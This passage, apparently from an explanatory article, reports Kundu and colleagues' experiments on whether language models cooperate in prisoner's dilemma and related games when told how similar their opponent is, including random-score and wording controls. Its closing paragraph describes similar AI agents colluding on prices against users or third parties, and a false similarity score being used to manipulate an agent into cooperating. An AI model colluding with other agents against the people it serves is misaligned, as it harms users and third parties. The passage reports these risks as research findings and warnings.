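The other games gave less regular results. In a public goods game, each of three players can keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally. The same calculation gives a similarity threshold of 50%, but Claude never contributed, and DeepSeek and Gemma did so at most 42% of the time. Only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60% or higher. In the stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone, the models already tended to hunt the stag. Similarity mattered mostly when it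 was low, because the models then treated the other player as less likely to join in.

### Coin tosses, wording and real measurements

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about how the other agent will choose. Kundu and colleagues tested the models on this by telling them where the score came from. Seven of the sources were existing tests, on subjects such as moral dilemmas, career interests and Newcomb-like problems. As a control, they also used scores for the similarity between two random series of coin tosses or die rolls, which an outside process had generated and assigned to the agents.

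The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated because coin tosses matched, although matching tosses are no evidence about anyone's choices. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the match was perfect. The wording also mattered more than it should have. An agent that is 30% different is also 70% similar, yet when the prompt gave the difference instead of the similarity, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed.

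These controls weaken the case that the models were following EDT. An EDT agent should care what its choice is evidence for, and that doesn't depend on whether the prompt counts similarities or differences. If both agents respond to the label in the same way, their choices are correlated even when the score is random. But under EDT, this correlation would also be a reason to cooperate when the score is low, and the models didn't.

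Kundu and colleagues then replaced the invented scores with real ones for five of the models. One method counted how often two models gave the same answers to a test. The other asked each model to judge how similar the other was from its answers and its reasoning. The models then played the prisoner's dilemma knowing only the score. An average of 1 means mutual defection and 2 means mutual cooperation:

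| Test behind the score | Average payoff, score from matching answers | Average payoff, score from models' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models often gave different answers to the exam questions, so the first method produced low similarity scores and almost every model defected. When the same models judged one another, they rated each other as very similar and mostly cooperated. The result therefore depended largely on how similarity was measured, and the experiment doesn't show which score better predicted how the models would play.

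There were no consequences outside the game either. A model that cooperates for imaginary points might act differently when managing someone's money. A model that recommends one-boxing in a questionnaire also might not cooperate with a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini defected against an opponent described as 100% similar, which is surprising if every major model favours one-boxing.

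### When the twins are real

The twin prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment for people, is becoming an ordinary situation for language models, because many users choose from the same few capable models and their agents then deal with one another. Exact twins are still rare. Kundu and colleagues note that they would need the same underlying model, compressed in the same way, with the same surrounding software and instructions. When two copies of a model negotiate for a buyer and a seller, their different instructions could affect their choices more than everything they share.

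Models could also estimate how similar they are to an opponent from experience instead of being told. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, who developed the theory of embedded equilibria, applied it to language models in 2026 by giving them records of earlier games. These records give a model more evidence than a single percentage does, though an opponent could still fake the similarity.

Cooperation between two agents can harm others. In another of Kundu and colleagues' games, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. A seller who undercuts the other takes some of its customers, so the standard analysis predicts that both will charge 2. If they cooperate, both charge 5 and their customers pay more. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude this way against users or third parties, and that someone could use a false similarity score to manipulate an agent into cooperating.
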